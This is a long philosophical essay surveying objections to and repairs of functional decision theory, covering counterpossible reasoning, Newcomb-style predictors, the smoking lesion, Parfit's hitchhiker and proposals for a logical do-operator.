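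Treating every output that F does not give as leading to a world worth $0 would distort the calculation in the opposite direction from vacuism. An agent would compare $0 with $990,000 if her function one-boxes, or with $11,000 if it two-boxes. FDT would then approve of whatever she was already going to do, at least if she expected to gain something by it.

One need not accept MacAskill's picture, in which the false sum changes everything that depends on arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to change only such things as displays, predictions and the choices of twins. When someone says that the calculator would have displayed 7337, she assumes that its atoms would have stayed as they are, and people understand her well enough. But she needs some reason why the false sum would change the display and not the atoms, and appealing to the "closest world" does not provide one.

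### Can the revised probabilities be probabilities?

Even if the atoms stay where they are, Schwarz's charge of incoherence remains. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, explains it with a simple case. Let P* be an agent's probability function after she supposes that A and not-A are both true. Presumably P*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1. A conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts, so P*(A) = 1 and P*(¬A) = 1. But the laws of probability also require P*(¬A) = 1 − P*(A) = 0, so P*(¬A) would have to be both 1 and 0.

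FDT does not ask an agent to suppose an explicit contradiction, but she has the same problem if she supposes that F outputs 2 while staying certain of the axioms of arithmetic. The axioms entail that F outputs 1, so she gives probability 1 to each output. Since F has only one output, the two probabilities cannot coherently add up to more than 1.

### What happens to the function's other outputs?

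Schwarz raises a further question, unrelated to logic. Suppose that FDT outputs B in one problem and B′ in a quite different problem. When an agent supposes that FDT outputs A in the first problem, may she hold fixed that it outputs B′ in the second? If she may not, he says, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

For example, a tenant is choosing between tea and coffee, and she values tea $1 more. Her landlord also follows FDT, which in his situation recommends raising her rent by $500. If she thinks there is even a 1% chance that he would have left the rent alone had FDT output "coffee" in her situation, that adds 0.01 × $500 = $5 to the expected value of coffee. This outweighs the $1, so she should drink coffee solely because of the supposed effect on her rent.

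Yudkowsky and Soares can block this case because the landlord's inputs differ from the tenant's. If a function is a table of inputs and outputs, one can change one row and leave the others alone. But FDT can't leave every other row alone, because cooperation between the twins in the red and blue rooms depends on two rows changing together. And if a function is a procedure, changing one row requires changing the procedure, which may well change other rows too. Schwarz adds that we understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event happens at a particular time. But a claim about what FDT outputs for a certain input is a general proposition, and he knows of no good model for supposing such propositions, even possible ones.

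### "Whatever algorithm I use"

Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, but he grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument and tries to free the theory from its reliance on counterpossibles. He first argues that most agents never need them. The sentence "the number of planets might have been nine" is true if it is about whatever number of planets there happens to be, and false if it is about the number eight, which could not have been nine. The question "what would happen if my decision algorithm output 'two-box'?" is ambiguous in the same way.

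On a fixed-function (*de re*) reading, "my decision algorithm" refers to F, the function that the agent actually runs. If F outputs "one-box", it is impossible for her algorithm to output "two-box". On a flexible (*de dicto*) reading, the phrase refers to whatever algorithm she runs in each possible world. She might have run an algorithm that two-boxes, so the supposition that her algorithm outputs "two-box" is false but possible. Schwarz had already suggested something close to the flexible reading, asking why the agent should not just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". He noted that Yudkowsky and Soares instead seem to assume that she is certain that she follows FDT and holds this fixed whatever she supposes.

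According to Kocurek, the flexible reading arguably gives the verdicts that FDT's advocates want. If the agent's algorithm, whatever it was, had output "two-box", Newcomb's predictor would very likely have foreseen it, so she should one-box. A smoker's lesion has been there since birth and would still be there whatever her algorithm had output, so she should smoke. Kocurek also discusses Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, in which Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from a book, written in advance, that lists the time and place of everyone's death. The man can stay and have a peaceful evening, or flee to Aleppo and arrive exhausted. CDT gives him no stable advice, because the more confident he is that he will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. Under FDT, he should stay, since the book would have said "Aleppo" if his algorithm had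 output "flee".

All this depends on how far back the supposed difference goes. If the agent had already been running another algorithm when the predictor studied her, the predictor would have studied that one. If her algorithm had changed only as she walked into the room, the box would contain what it contains now, and two-boxing would gain her $1,000. Kocurek describes the algorithm's output as in effect a "common cause" of the decision and the prediction, which favors the earlier date. But the difference must not go back too far. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the smoking lesion, the lesion determines which decision function the agent runs, so a difference that went back to the origin of her algorithm could change the lesion too. The phrase "whatever algorithm I use" leaves open how far back the difference should go.

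### When the supposition is still impossible

Kocurek thinks that the flexible reading also suits human beings better, because most people cannot tell by introspection which algorithm they use. The question of what would have happened if F had given a different output is relevant only to someone who is certain that she runs F. In fact she needs more than this. Let W stand for whatever algorithm she uses, and read the double bar as "on the subjunctive supposition that". The fixed-function reading seems to assume a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness, which in slightly simplified notation is:

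P(W = F ‖ W outputs a) = P(W = F ‖ F outputs a) = 1

The agent must remain certain that she runs F both when she supposes that whatever algorithm she runs outputs a and when she supposes that F outputs a. Being certain now is not enough, because she might have just read her own source code and still think that if she were to two-box, she would have been running a different algorithm.

If the condition holds, the two readings have the same consequences. If we suppose that W outputs a, then by Counterfactual Robustness W is still F, so F outputs a. If we suppose instead that F outputs a, then W is still F, so W outputs a. Each supposition makes the other certain, and Kocurek assumes that suppositions related in this way have the same consequences. An agent who meets the condition therefore can't avoid the impossible supposition by switching to the flexible reading.

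Counterfactual Robustness is a demanding condition. Kocurek notes that it conflicts with Daniel Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, according to which every possible world is more similar to the actual world than any impossible world is. In some possible worlds, the agent runs an algorithm that two-boxes. To meet Counterfactual Robustness, she has to pass over all of these worlds in favor of an impossible world where F two-boxes.

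Huang and Wen's logic rules this out as well. Their semantics evaluates a metaphysically possible supposition only at metaphysically possible worlds. F outputs "one-box" in all of those worlds, so in any of them where the agent's algorithm outputs "two-box", she is not running F. The counterfactual "if whatever algorithm I use output 'two-box', I would still be using F" is therefore false in the stronger of their two systems. An agent who knows what F outputs cannot meet Counterfactual Robustness and also accept this logic. This seems to me to favor the flexible reading, though a defender of FDT could answer that Huang and Wen designed their rules for ordinary counterfactuals and not for deliberation.

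Kocurek allows that some agents may meet the condition. A person might learn what her algorithm is from years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans. A decision theorist might find the arguments for a theory so convincing that she is certain she would follow it whatever it output. He takes the case of artificial agents more seriously, because they may have access to their own source code and FDT's developers had them in mind. FDT's advocates also tend to talk about what FDT itself outputs, which suggests an agent who knows that she runs FDT and would keep that belief under any supposition. So the flexible reading removes the problem for most people, but perhaps not for the agents FDT's advocates care most about.

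### Does the twin change too?

Yudkowsky and Soares considered something close to the flexible reading and rejected it. They describe a variant, FDT′, in which the agent asks, "What if I made my decisions using a different decision function?" An agent whose actual function is d works out how well she would do if she ran each of several other functions instead, and then imitates the best. Yudkowsky and Soares object that Newcomb's predictor predicts the output of d. To keep the prediction in line with the act, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like the other function. This is again a counterpossible, so they think FDT′ does not avoid the problem.

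This objection seems hasty in Newcomb's problem, because we can suppose that the agent had been running a different function all along, without supposing that d behaves differently. A predictor who studied her would then have studied that other function and predicted its output correctly.

The objection is much stronger in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Kocurek does not discuss. The twin just runs the same function in another room, and she did not study the agent. If the two are clones with the same upbringing, perhaps whatever made one of them run a different function would have made the other do so too. But if they developed independently, like the two calculators that humans and aliens build on opposite sides of the universe, the most natural view is that the twin would still have run the original function even if the agent had run a different one.

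Let t be the agent's probability that the twin's algorithm would have differed along with hers, and suppose that both in fact cooperate. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000. Defecting is worth $1,000t + $1,001,000(1 − t), which equals $1,001,000 − $1,000,000t. So she should cooperate if t is greater than 0.001, and the threshold is the same if both in fact defect. If she is sure that the twin would not have changed, then t = 0 and she should defect, as CDT recommends.

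On the fixed-function reading she doesn't need to ask about t, because Soares and Levinstein hold that all copies of a function give the same output "even counterfactually". When she supposes the impossible output, she therefore supposes it for every copy, however remote. The flexible reading gives up this link between copies, which was a large part of the point of FDT.

A defender of the flexible reading could have the agent suppose something about "whatever algorithm my twin and I share" instead of "whatever algorithm I use". The output of the shared algorithm is also contingent, since they might have shared one that defects. In every world where they share one that defects, both defect, so cooperation has the better outcome. But now the verdict depends on how she describes her algorithm. "Mine" can lead to defection and "ours" leads to cooperation, although both pick out the same function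 in the actual world. She would need a reason to prefer "ours", and it couldn't be that her twin's output depends on the same function as her own, because the flexible reading was supposed to do without that dependence.

### Three ways to suppose the impossible

FDT still needs counterpossibles that are not all trivially true, both for agents who meet Counterfactual Robustness and for anyone who wants the twin's output to change automatically with the agent's. Kocurek lists three families of accounts of such counterpossibles.

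Similarity accounts keep the standard theory but add impossible worlds, in which impossible propositions can be true. "If F output 'two-box', the opaque box would be empty" is then true if the box is empty in the closest worlds, possible or not, where F outputs "two-box". This allows some counterpossibles to be false. But F outputs "two-box" in many different impossible worlds. In one, the predictor foresaw that output. In another, the predictor expected "one-box". In MacAskill's example, there are no atoms. FDT needs the first of these worlds to be the closest, and adding impossible worlds to the theory doesn't by itself make it so.

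Huang and Wen's system, a recent logic of this kind, leaves much to be filled in. They divide worlds into three layers. Some worlds are metaphysically possible. Others violate a metaphysical necessity, for instance because gold has atomic number 50, but still obey classical logic. In the rest, which they call anti-logical, even the laws of logic can fail. They place Hobbes's squared circle in the anti-logical layer, and F giving an output that it does not actually give presumably belongs there too. In that layer a model assigns truth values to complex sentences one at a time, so a sentence and its negation can both be true, and nothing need follow from anything else. The logic therefore doesn't determine whether "if F output 'two-box', the box would be full" is true, which depends on the worlds and truth values one writes into the model.

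One could instead put the false output in the middle layer, on the grounds that the axioms of arithmetic are not laws of logic. The agent could then keep using classical logic, but she would have to give up some of the axioms. Schwarz anticipated this option when he warned that all bets are off once she is unsure whether 0 = 1. Huang and Wen do not discuss probability or choice, so their work doesn't show how she should assign probabilities or choose in this case.

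Grounding accounts extend causal graphs to include nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. This approach is the closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's own, which uses a graph with a variable for the decision function's output. It partly avoids Schwarz's worry about probability. An agent's model of Newcomb's problem might have nodes only for the function's output, her act, the prediction, the contents of the box and her payoff. She can set the output to "two-box" and compute ordinary probabilities for the rest, because no node represents the axioms of arithmetic. If she adds such a node, with an arrow from it to the function's output, the intervention cuts the arrow. Within the model, the axioms stay true while the output changes, and the probabilities of the combinations she considers still add up to 1. But she is then treating the axioms and the output as independent, when the axioms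 in fact entail the output. That may be acceptable in a model used only for working out what to do, but someone still has to decide which other arrows the graph should contain.

Kocurek doubts that any single similarity ordering or graph will work in every case, and suggests developing different ones for different applications. Artificial agents might even learn by standard machine learning which of them yield the most utility across a range of typical scenarios. This could produce an agent that acts in a definite way, but what it learned would depend on how its trainers measured performance. If they compare agents by their average winnings, and the predictor fills the boxes separately for each agent, agents that use a graph with an arrow from the function to the prediction will win more. If the trainers instead fix the contents of the boxes first and compare what different agents would take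 from the same boxes, those agents will get $1,000 less each time. Causal decision theorists and FDT's advocates disagree about which comparison is right, so training cannot settle their dispute. Kocurek himself says it would be more satisfactory to have an account of how agents should assess the probability of a counterpossible.

The remaining family, developed by Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak, doesn't use impossible worlds. On their view, to suppose something impossible is to change how one interprets one's words. Intuitionists, for example, reject the classical law that "A or not A" is always true. To work out what would be the case if they were right, one interprets "or" and "not" as they do and then asks which sentences are true. In general, one looks for pairs of an interpretation and a possible world that make the supposition true, and checks whether the consequent is true at those pairs.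 Kocurek and Jerzak proved that this yields the same logic as impossible worlds for a simple language of conditionals, but the two approaches differ in richer languages.

Kocurek thinks this also explains how people can know counterpossibles, since they can generally reason about alternative interpretations. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could read "F" as the name of some other function that outputs "two-box", and consider a possible world where she runs it. If she also keeps "my twin runs F" true under the new reading, then her twin runs the other function in that world too. If she keeps only "I run F" true, the twin may still run the original function. So reinterpretation can change which function the twin runs, but only if the agent already knows which sentences to preserve.

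### Two kinds of "not"

Kocurek also uses reinterpretation to answer the worry about probability. He distinguishes the logical words that an agent uses in her own thinking from those that a theorist uses to describe her. An intuitionist may not be certain of "A or not A" in her own sense of "or" and "not". A theorist who uses classical logic can still give probability 1 to the claim that the intuitionist is either in a world where A is true or in one where it isn't. For Kocurek, the laws of probability apply to the theorist's description.

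Write ¬ and ∧ for the agent's "not" and "and", and − and ∩ for the theorist's. After she supposes A ∧ ¬A, we have

P*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1, P*(A) = 1, P*(¬A) = 1,

but also

P*(−A) = 1 − P*(A) = 0 and P*(A ∩ −A) = 0.

The earlier argument reached a contradiction by applying the rule P*(¬A) = 1 − P*(A) to the agent's "not". The rule holds for the theorist's "not", under which "¬A" is true exactly when "A" is not true. Once the agent has shifted the meaning of ¬, "¬A" and "A" can be true in the same cases, so both sentences can have probability 1 without breaking any law of probability.

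The same approach helps with FDT's supposition. The agent can be certain of the axioms, certain that F outputs 2, and certain of the sentence "F does not output 2", as long as "not" no longer means for her what it means for the theorist. But to compute an expected utility, she needs states that exclude one another in the theorist's sense. If "the box is full" and "the box is empty" could both have probability 1, the weights would again add up to more than 1. Kocurek's distinction makes it possible to choose states that do exclude one another, which is enough to answer the charge that no probability function could do what FDT requires.

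Schwarz has another objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT, and it applies even if supposing an output that the algorithm does not give is coherent. The theorem requires that when an agent supposes an act, she becomes certain that she performs it. But if a blackmailer rarely threatens people who seem likely to refuse, an agent who supposes that FDT outputs "refuse" should conclude that she probably won't be blackmailed, and so won't refuse anything. She should then think it unlikely that she refuses, whereas the theorem requires her to be certain that she does.

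Kocurek does not claim to have a complete theory of counterpossibles. They have a vast number of possible interpretations, of which agents use only a few that they find reasonable. Which ones are reasonable depends on the context, and he concedes that in this sense the problem remains. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent who supposes that F outputs "two-box" can coherently assign a probability of 0.01 to the opaque box being full, because the prediction would have changed with F. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000. She can just as coherently assign a probability of 0.99, because the prediction has already been made. Two-boxing is then worth $991,000, which is $1,000 more than one-boxing.

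## Working out what else would change

Even if an FDT agent can coherently suppose that her algorithm gives a different output, she still has to decide what else to suppose. Under Soares and Levinstein's rule, exact copies of her algorithm change together, but most of the systems FDT's supporters want it to cover are not copies. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing one person's algorithm would also change her brother's, or whether changing one AI model's algorithm would change its successor's. A realistic version of Newcomb's predictor raises the same problem.

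### A predictor who knows only the agent's nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that a predictor can beat chance without representing the agent's reasoning. For example, Scots might tend to one-box and English people to two-box, and the predictor might know only the agent's nationality. Or the predictor might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave that box behind.

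Newcomb's problem doesn't need a very accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with probability r, an EDT agent expects $1,000,000r from one-boxing and $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r from two-boxing, so she one-boxes whenever r is above 0.5005. MacAskill argues that most ways of reaching that accuracy involve nothing like running her algorithm. On the most natural reading, FDT then treats the correlation as merely statistical and recommends two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing motivated the theory. Counting algorithms similar to hers doesn't help, because a predictor who looks up her birthplace isn't running one of those either.

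Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in these cases, where the agent's choice is evidence about the box, and one-box only where the prediction depends on her decision function. MacAskill answered that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. That is probably true for many one-boxers, but they can follow EDT. Anyone who wants to ignore the smoking lesion has to ignore some correlations between choices and outcomes. A predictor could use any correlation that FDT ignores, so FDT cannot recommend one-boxing in every version of the problem.

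Demski also argued that even the predictor who knows only nationalities might depend on the agent's algorithm to some extent. Suppose the agent is Scottish, 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is connected with why she two-boxes. If she had one-boxed, the other readers might well have one-boxed too. Demski conceded that a 10% shift may not be enough to change the prediction.

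Whether the readers' choices are enough to justify one-boxing depends on how the predictor uses the information about Scots. Suppose that the readers all choose as the agent does, and that a fraction s of the other Scots one-box. Then the fraction of all Scots who one-box is 0.9s + 0.1 if she one-boxes and 0.9s if she doesn't. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot when most Scots one-box, the readers make a difference only when s is between about 0.44 and 0.56. Outside that range, she should two-box. But if the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the fraction of Scots who one-box, the readers add 0.1 to her chance of a million, which is worth $100,000, so she should one-box. Under this rule, she would break even if only one Scot in a thousand chose as she does.

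She can find out the predictor's rule by ordinary means, but it is harder to find out whether the other readers would have chosen differently. The fairy tale is a common cause of their choices, just as Skyrms's lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer. Supposing she one-boxes doesn't change who read the tale, any more than supposing she refrains from smoking changes who has the lesion. So the link Demski describes must depend on reasoning the readers share. It exists if the readers learned a way of thinking about choices from the tale and now apply it. If they only acquired a fondness for transparent boxes, the tale resembles the lesion, and an FDT agent should ignore it. Real upbringings presumably do some of both, and Demski's reply doesn't give a way to separate the two effects.

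### Replacing the counterpossible with a conditional probability

Bentham's Bulldog considers an "obvious-sounding solution" in which the agent asks how much money she would expect to get if she learned that her algorithm was disposed to one-box, and how much if she learned that it was disposed to two-box. She doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. She also doesn't need a measure of similarity, because the probability that her brother cooperates given that she does is an ordinary conditional probability.

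But this repair turns FDT into updateless EDT, which evaluates a policy by how well an agent would expect to do if she learned that she had it, before taking some or all of her observations into account. Suppose half of all people are born with a gene that correlates with two-boxing, so that 90% of carriers two-box and 90% of non-carriers one-box. The predictor checks only for the gene and fills the box for non-carriers. If the agent learned that her algorithm one-boxes, she would be 90% confident that the box is full and would expect $900,000. If she learned that it two-boxes, she would expect 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The repaired theory therefore recommends one-boxing, whereas FDT's supporters want her to ignore the gene and two-box. For the same reason, the repaired theory recommends not smoking in Skyrms's problem.

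This counterexample works if the gene affects the algorithm itself, but not if the gene only affects an input, for instance by producing a craving that she can feel. In the second case, her algorithm responds to a craving the same way whether or not she has the gene, so she learns nothing about the gene from knowing that response. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the smoking lesion, the lesion determines which of two decision functions a person runs, so they can't both adopt the repair and keep their verdict on their own version of the problem.

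A supporter of FDT might consider giving up that verdict, especially since Bentham's Bulldog claims that followers of EDT tend to finish better off in the smoking lesion problem, on the grounds that they are less likely to smoke and so have better health on average. This holds only if the lesion also makes people less likely to follow EDT, because refraining goes with good health only where the lesion helps to explain who refrains. Suppose that 1,000 people adopt EDT, that half of them have the lesion, and that all of them refrain from smoking. Adopting EDT has not removed anyone's lesion, so about 500 of them get cancer. If all of them had smoked, about 500 would still have got cancer, and each person would have been $1,000 better off.

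### Counting only other algorithms

One might instead let the agent use conditional probabilities, but only for the outputs of other algorithms. For each output her own algorithm might give, she asks what the other algorithms would probably output if hers gave that one, and adds up the utility that results from her output and theirs. She can then smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion isn't an algorithm and so she doesn't condition its probability on her choice.

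Bentham's Bulldog replies by changing the case slightly. The lesion is harmless in itself, but an algorithm checks each person for it and, if she has it, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Not smoking is now evidence about what another algorithm did, so the repaired theory tells the agent not to smoke. Yet her choice has no more influence on her health than it had in the original case.

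This counterexample succeeds, and it would work even without the artificial checking algorithm. A cell that reads a gene and makes a protein arguably follows a rule from inputs to outputs, so we can find something like an algorithm behind a great many correlations. Using an algorithm therefore doesn't distinguish Newcomb's predictor from a lesion.

A more promising restriction, which Bentham's Bulldog doesn't discuss, would count only algorithms that are the same as the agent's or that take a description of her algorithm as input. The agent could then ignore the lesion checker, which takes the state of an artery as input, but not a predictor who simulates her. But a description can be more or less complete. A psychologist's notes from ten interviews describe some of her reasoning, and a list of her past choices describes only its results. The restriction would also exclude her brother, who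 neither runs her algorithm nor examines it.

Bentham's Bulldog says FDT needs a precise measure of how similar two algorithms are. The measure can't depend on how well the two agents' decisions correlate, or FDT would again take genes into account. It also can't depend on irrelevant features, such as whether the agents make similar jokes. Bentham's Bulldog considers it obvious that no single such measure is better than all the others.

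Even if that is so, some recommendations don't require a precise measure. Suppose cooperating costs the agent c, the other player's cooperation is worth b to her, and d is the probability that the other player's choice would have changed along with hers. She should cooperate if d × b is greater than c. In the prisoner's dilemma with a million dollars at stake, d only has to be above 0.001, the same threshold as with the twin, so she should cooperate with her brother whether a measure puts d at 0.2 or 0.9. If b is $3 and c is $2, d has to be above two-thirds, so she should cooperate if d is 0.9 but not if it is 0.2. FDT's supporters still have to rule out the view that only exact copies change together, because on that view d is zero for the brother however much is at stake.

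### Sharp jumps

MacAskill argues that FDT will have implausible discontinuities wherever it draws the line between predictions and mere correlations. He imagines a physical process S that tends to make people one-box and also tends to put money in their opaque boxes. If S does both directly, it is like the lesion, and FDT recommends two-boxing. But if another agent examines S, sees that it will make someone one-box, and puts the money in that person's box, then the agent is making a prediction, and MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to recommend one-boxing. He thinks it is arbitrary that adding this agent should change the recommendation.

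We can also imagine a series of such go-betweens, each of whom understands a little less of what they are doing than the one before. Somewhere in the series, FDT's recommendation switches. Alternatively, S could gradually become more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a predictor. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny change in the physical makeup of S could determine how many boxes one should take.

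The two critics seem to disagree about what FDT recommends when there is a go-between. The predictor in Bentham's Bulldog's gene case is also an agent looking at a physical process, and Bentham's Bulldog assumes that FDT recommends two-boxing there. This seems the better interpretation. A go-between who only knows that S goes with one-boxing would fill the box whatever the decision-maker's function output, whereas the prediction would depend on her function if the go-between worked out how S affects her reasoning and followed that reasoning to its conclusion. So adding an agent makes no difference in itself. But a go-between could follow her reasoning to any extent, from not at all to completely, so MacAskill could rebuild his series with such cases.

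Demski replied that every expected utility theory has jumps of this sort. If one act has an expected value of 1 and another has an expected value of 0.999, a very small change can reverse the recommendation. CDT's recommendation can also flip while the correlations between acts and outcomes stay the same. For example, if a coin decides which of two causal structures is in place, a very slight change in the coin's bias may change which act CDT recommends.

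This is a good reply if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent is unsure whether it holds. If q is her probability that the prediction depends on her function, the advantage of one-boxing in the standard version of Newcomb's problem is

$979,000q − $1,000(1 − q) = $980,000q − $1,000,

which is zero when q is about 0.001. As q passes this point, the recommendation flips, but the two options are worth almost the same, so the flip is harmless.

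The reply doesn't work if dependence is all or nothing and the agent knows exactly where the boundary is, because one more atom in S could then change the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000. In Demski's examples, by contrast, the expected values change gradually. CDT does allow large jumps in value, for instance when the last strand of a wire connects a switch to a bomb, but that strand also makes a large difference to what happens when someone presses the switch. In MacAskill's series, people's choices and the contents of their boxes can be the same on both sides of the boundary. FDT's supporters therefore have a good reason to look for a notion of dependence that comes in degrees.

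### Parfit's hitchhiker and the logical do-operator

*Operationalizing FDT* (Hebbar 2026), a post on the Alignment Forum, tries to provide the missing rules. Hebbar published it in March, three months before Bentham's Bulldog wrote that no one had a plausible story of what a solution would look like.

The post begins with Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. Being rescued is worth 1,000 to her, and paying costs her 1. Once she is in town, a follower of CDT refuses to pay, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. A follower of EDT also refuses, because she already knows that the driver rescued her and paying would be no further evidence of it. The driver can foresee this, so he usually leaves such people in the desert.

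FDT's supporters want the traveller to pay. If her algorithm outputs "pay", the driver rescues her and she ends up with 999. If it outputs "refuse", he leaves her behind and she gets nothing. But by the time she chooses, she can see that she is in town, and in a graph of what depends on her algorithm, her being in town is downstream of its output. It therefore matters in FDT whether intervening on that output erases her knowledge of where she is. The same question makes no difference in ordinary causal graphs, because the effects of an act lie in the future and the agent hasn't observed them when she chooses.

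To define what Hebbar calls the logical do-operator, one therefore has to make two choices. One is whether the agent forgets what she has observed downstream of her decision. The other is whether she cuts the arrows that lead into the decision. In every case, she then conditions on the output she is considering. This gives four theories:

| | Remember downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
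| **Cut incoming arrows** | Cut only: refuses to pay | Cut and forget: pays |
| **Keep incoming arrows** | Ordinary EDT: refuses to pay | Forget only: pays |

Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time. (If he were never wrong, nobody who refuses would reach town, so an agent who remembered being there could not condition on refusing.) If the traveller remembers that she is in town, paying gives her 999 and refusing gives her 1,000. If she forgets that she is in town, paying is worth 0.99 × 999, or about 989, and refusing is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Cutting the incoming arrows doesn't change these figures, because nothing upstream of her decision affects the payoff except through it. Under the two theories that recommend refusing, she could still pay if she had committed herself in advance, but she wouldn't pay automatically.

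Whether to cut the incoming arrows matters in logical XOR blackmail. An agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money is not upstream of dying. If she keeps the arrows, burning the money is still evidence that she will live, so she burns it. If she cuts them, she keeps the money. Hebbar is unsure which theory is better but tentatively cuts the arrows. Keeping them also seems more likely to make an agent cooperate with distant strangers whose choices correlate with hers.

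The "forget only" theory is a version of updateless EDT, so Bentham's Bulldog's gene is a counterexample to it as well. The "cut and forget" theory avoids the counterexample if the graph has an arrow from the gene to the output of the agent's algorithm. The operator cuts that arrow, which leaves the probability that the agent has the gene unchanged, so she two-boxes. By the same reasoning, she smokes in Skyrms's problem. Hebbar does not claim this result, calls the smoking lesion "extremely confusing", and takes no clear position even on whether the situation is possible for a reasonable agent. But the result follows for any graph in which the lesion is upstream of the algorithm's output and there is no path from the output to cancer.

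An agent who counts one decision as controlling several copies of herself also has to be careful about what she learns from her observations. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. Under a rule called the self-indication assumption, which favors possibilities that contain more observers in her position, she should think on waking that the probability of tails is 2/3. Now suppose that each time she wakes, the experimenters offer her a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. She knows that she will make the same choice at both wakings, so she counts tails as worth $2. The bet seems to be worth

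2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = $0.33,

and she accepts. But over many tosses, this policy wins $2 half the time and loses $3 half the time, so she loses an average of $0.50 per toss. She has counted the extra waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff.

Hebbar expects FDT to have this problem by default, as EDT does, and proposes that the agent never update her probabilities on observations, though she can still update to some extent on logical arguments. The proposal has to distinguish working out a sum in her head, which can change her probabilities, from reading the answer off a calculator, which can't. Hebbar calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" but doesn't know whether there is a better way.

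### Drawing the graph

The logical do-operator can't be applied without a graph, and Hebbar proposes to derive the graph from facts about conditional independence. Two facts are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, you learn nothing more about either one from the other. For example, if the agent's output affects the prediction and the prediction alone determines what is in the box, anyone who knows the prediction learns nothing more about the box from her output. Statisticians can partly reconstruct ordinary causal graphs from such patterns. Hebbar suspects that the same patterns are enough to define what it means for one logical fact to "cause" another.

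This works better when there are more facts to compare. Suppose we know only that the agent's output correlates with the prediction. An arrow from the output to the prediction fits this, but so does an arrow from the prediction to the output. In the second case, intervening on the output doesn't change the prediction, so the agent should two-box. Now add a third fact, whether the predictor misread his notes, which correlates with the prediction but not with the agent's output. If the prediction affected her output, a misreading would normally correlate with her output too, so we can rule out that direction.

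However, we can't yet rule out a gene that influences both her output and the prediction, with no arrow between them. We would have to add the gene to the graph and check whether her output still correlates with the prediction among people who have the gene, and among people who don't. Hebbar acknowledges that different graphs can fit the same probabilities but behave differently under intervention. Hebbar answers that real causal graphs are very rich, so if one thing does not cause another, some pattern will probably reveal it. This is plausible when we know which genes to test for, but an agent may not have thought of the factor she needs to include.

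She also has to be uncertain about the facts in question. If she is certain that her algorithm outputs "one-box", conditioning on anything else leaves the probability of that fact at 1, so under her probabilities it is independent of everything else. Hebbar proposes three ways around this.

The simplest approach is to take the model of the world the agent already uses when she is uncertain about logical facts, and return it to a state in which she didn't know her output. She might restore an earlier state, or find some way to erase the arguments that convinced her. A reasonable model of the world might not allow either, and Hebbar has no specific method for doing it. The choice of state also matters, because if she goes back to a time before she knew how the predictor works, the correlation between her output and the prediction may disappear along with her knowledge of the output.

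She could also use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. She could rewind it to a step at which it was still uncertain about her output. This defines the earlier state precisely, though she still has to choose a step.

The remaining proposal doesn't require her to forget anything. It adapts a concept from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity K(X) of a string of symbols X is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the algorithmic mutual information of two strings is, roughly,

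K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y),

which measures how much shorter a program can be if it prints both strings together. Similarly, let L(A) be the length of the shortest proof of a proposition A. Two propositions are dependent if

L(A and B) < L(A) + L(B).

Suppose it takes 1,000 steps to prove what the agent's algorithm outputs and 1,000 to prove what her brother's algorithm outputs, but only 1,200 to prove both. Then the two proofs share about 800 steps. Hebbar would use heuristic arguments instead of proofs, because people can become very confident of something without a proof.

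This measure of similarity is quite close to the one Bentham's Bulldog demands. It doesn't depend on how often the brother's decisions match the agent's, and it ignores their similar jokes unless their sense of humour plays a part in the shortest derivation of what they choose. But the measure doesn't determine what the brother would have done if the agent's output had been different. A reader of Hebbar's post asked whether it captures only positive dependence, given that a proof of A can never make B harder to prove. If the brother works through the agent's algorithm and then does the opposite, their derivations share nearly all their steps, just as they would if he did the same as her. The measure is also symmetrical, so it can't by itself determine which way an arrow points. Hebbar would want to check that the resulting graphs match the intuitive idea of logical causation.

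In Hebbar's full procedure, the agent first draws a graph of how she intuitively thinks the relevant logical facts are connected. She checks whether her probabilities have the conditional independences that the graph implies, and revises the graph until they do. Then she applies the do-operator. Hebbar says that a proper formalization would eliminate the intuitive guess. For now, the guess can affect her decision, because several graphs may pass the check. Suppose one agent starts with an arrow from her output to the prediction, and another starts with an unknown gene causing both. They may both find no reason to revise their graphs, in which case the first will one-box and the second will two-box.

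### Erasing what one knows about one's own choice

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) also has the agent forget something, but for a different reason. Leong thinks a counterfactual about a choice should ultimately describe a consistent world. To consider an output that her function f doesn't have, the agent should imagine a similar function f′ that does have it, rather than imagine that f does. She should then substitute f′ for f in every process linked to hers. If what she knows is compatible with only one choice, she has to forget some of it before she has a decision to make.

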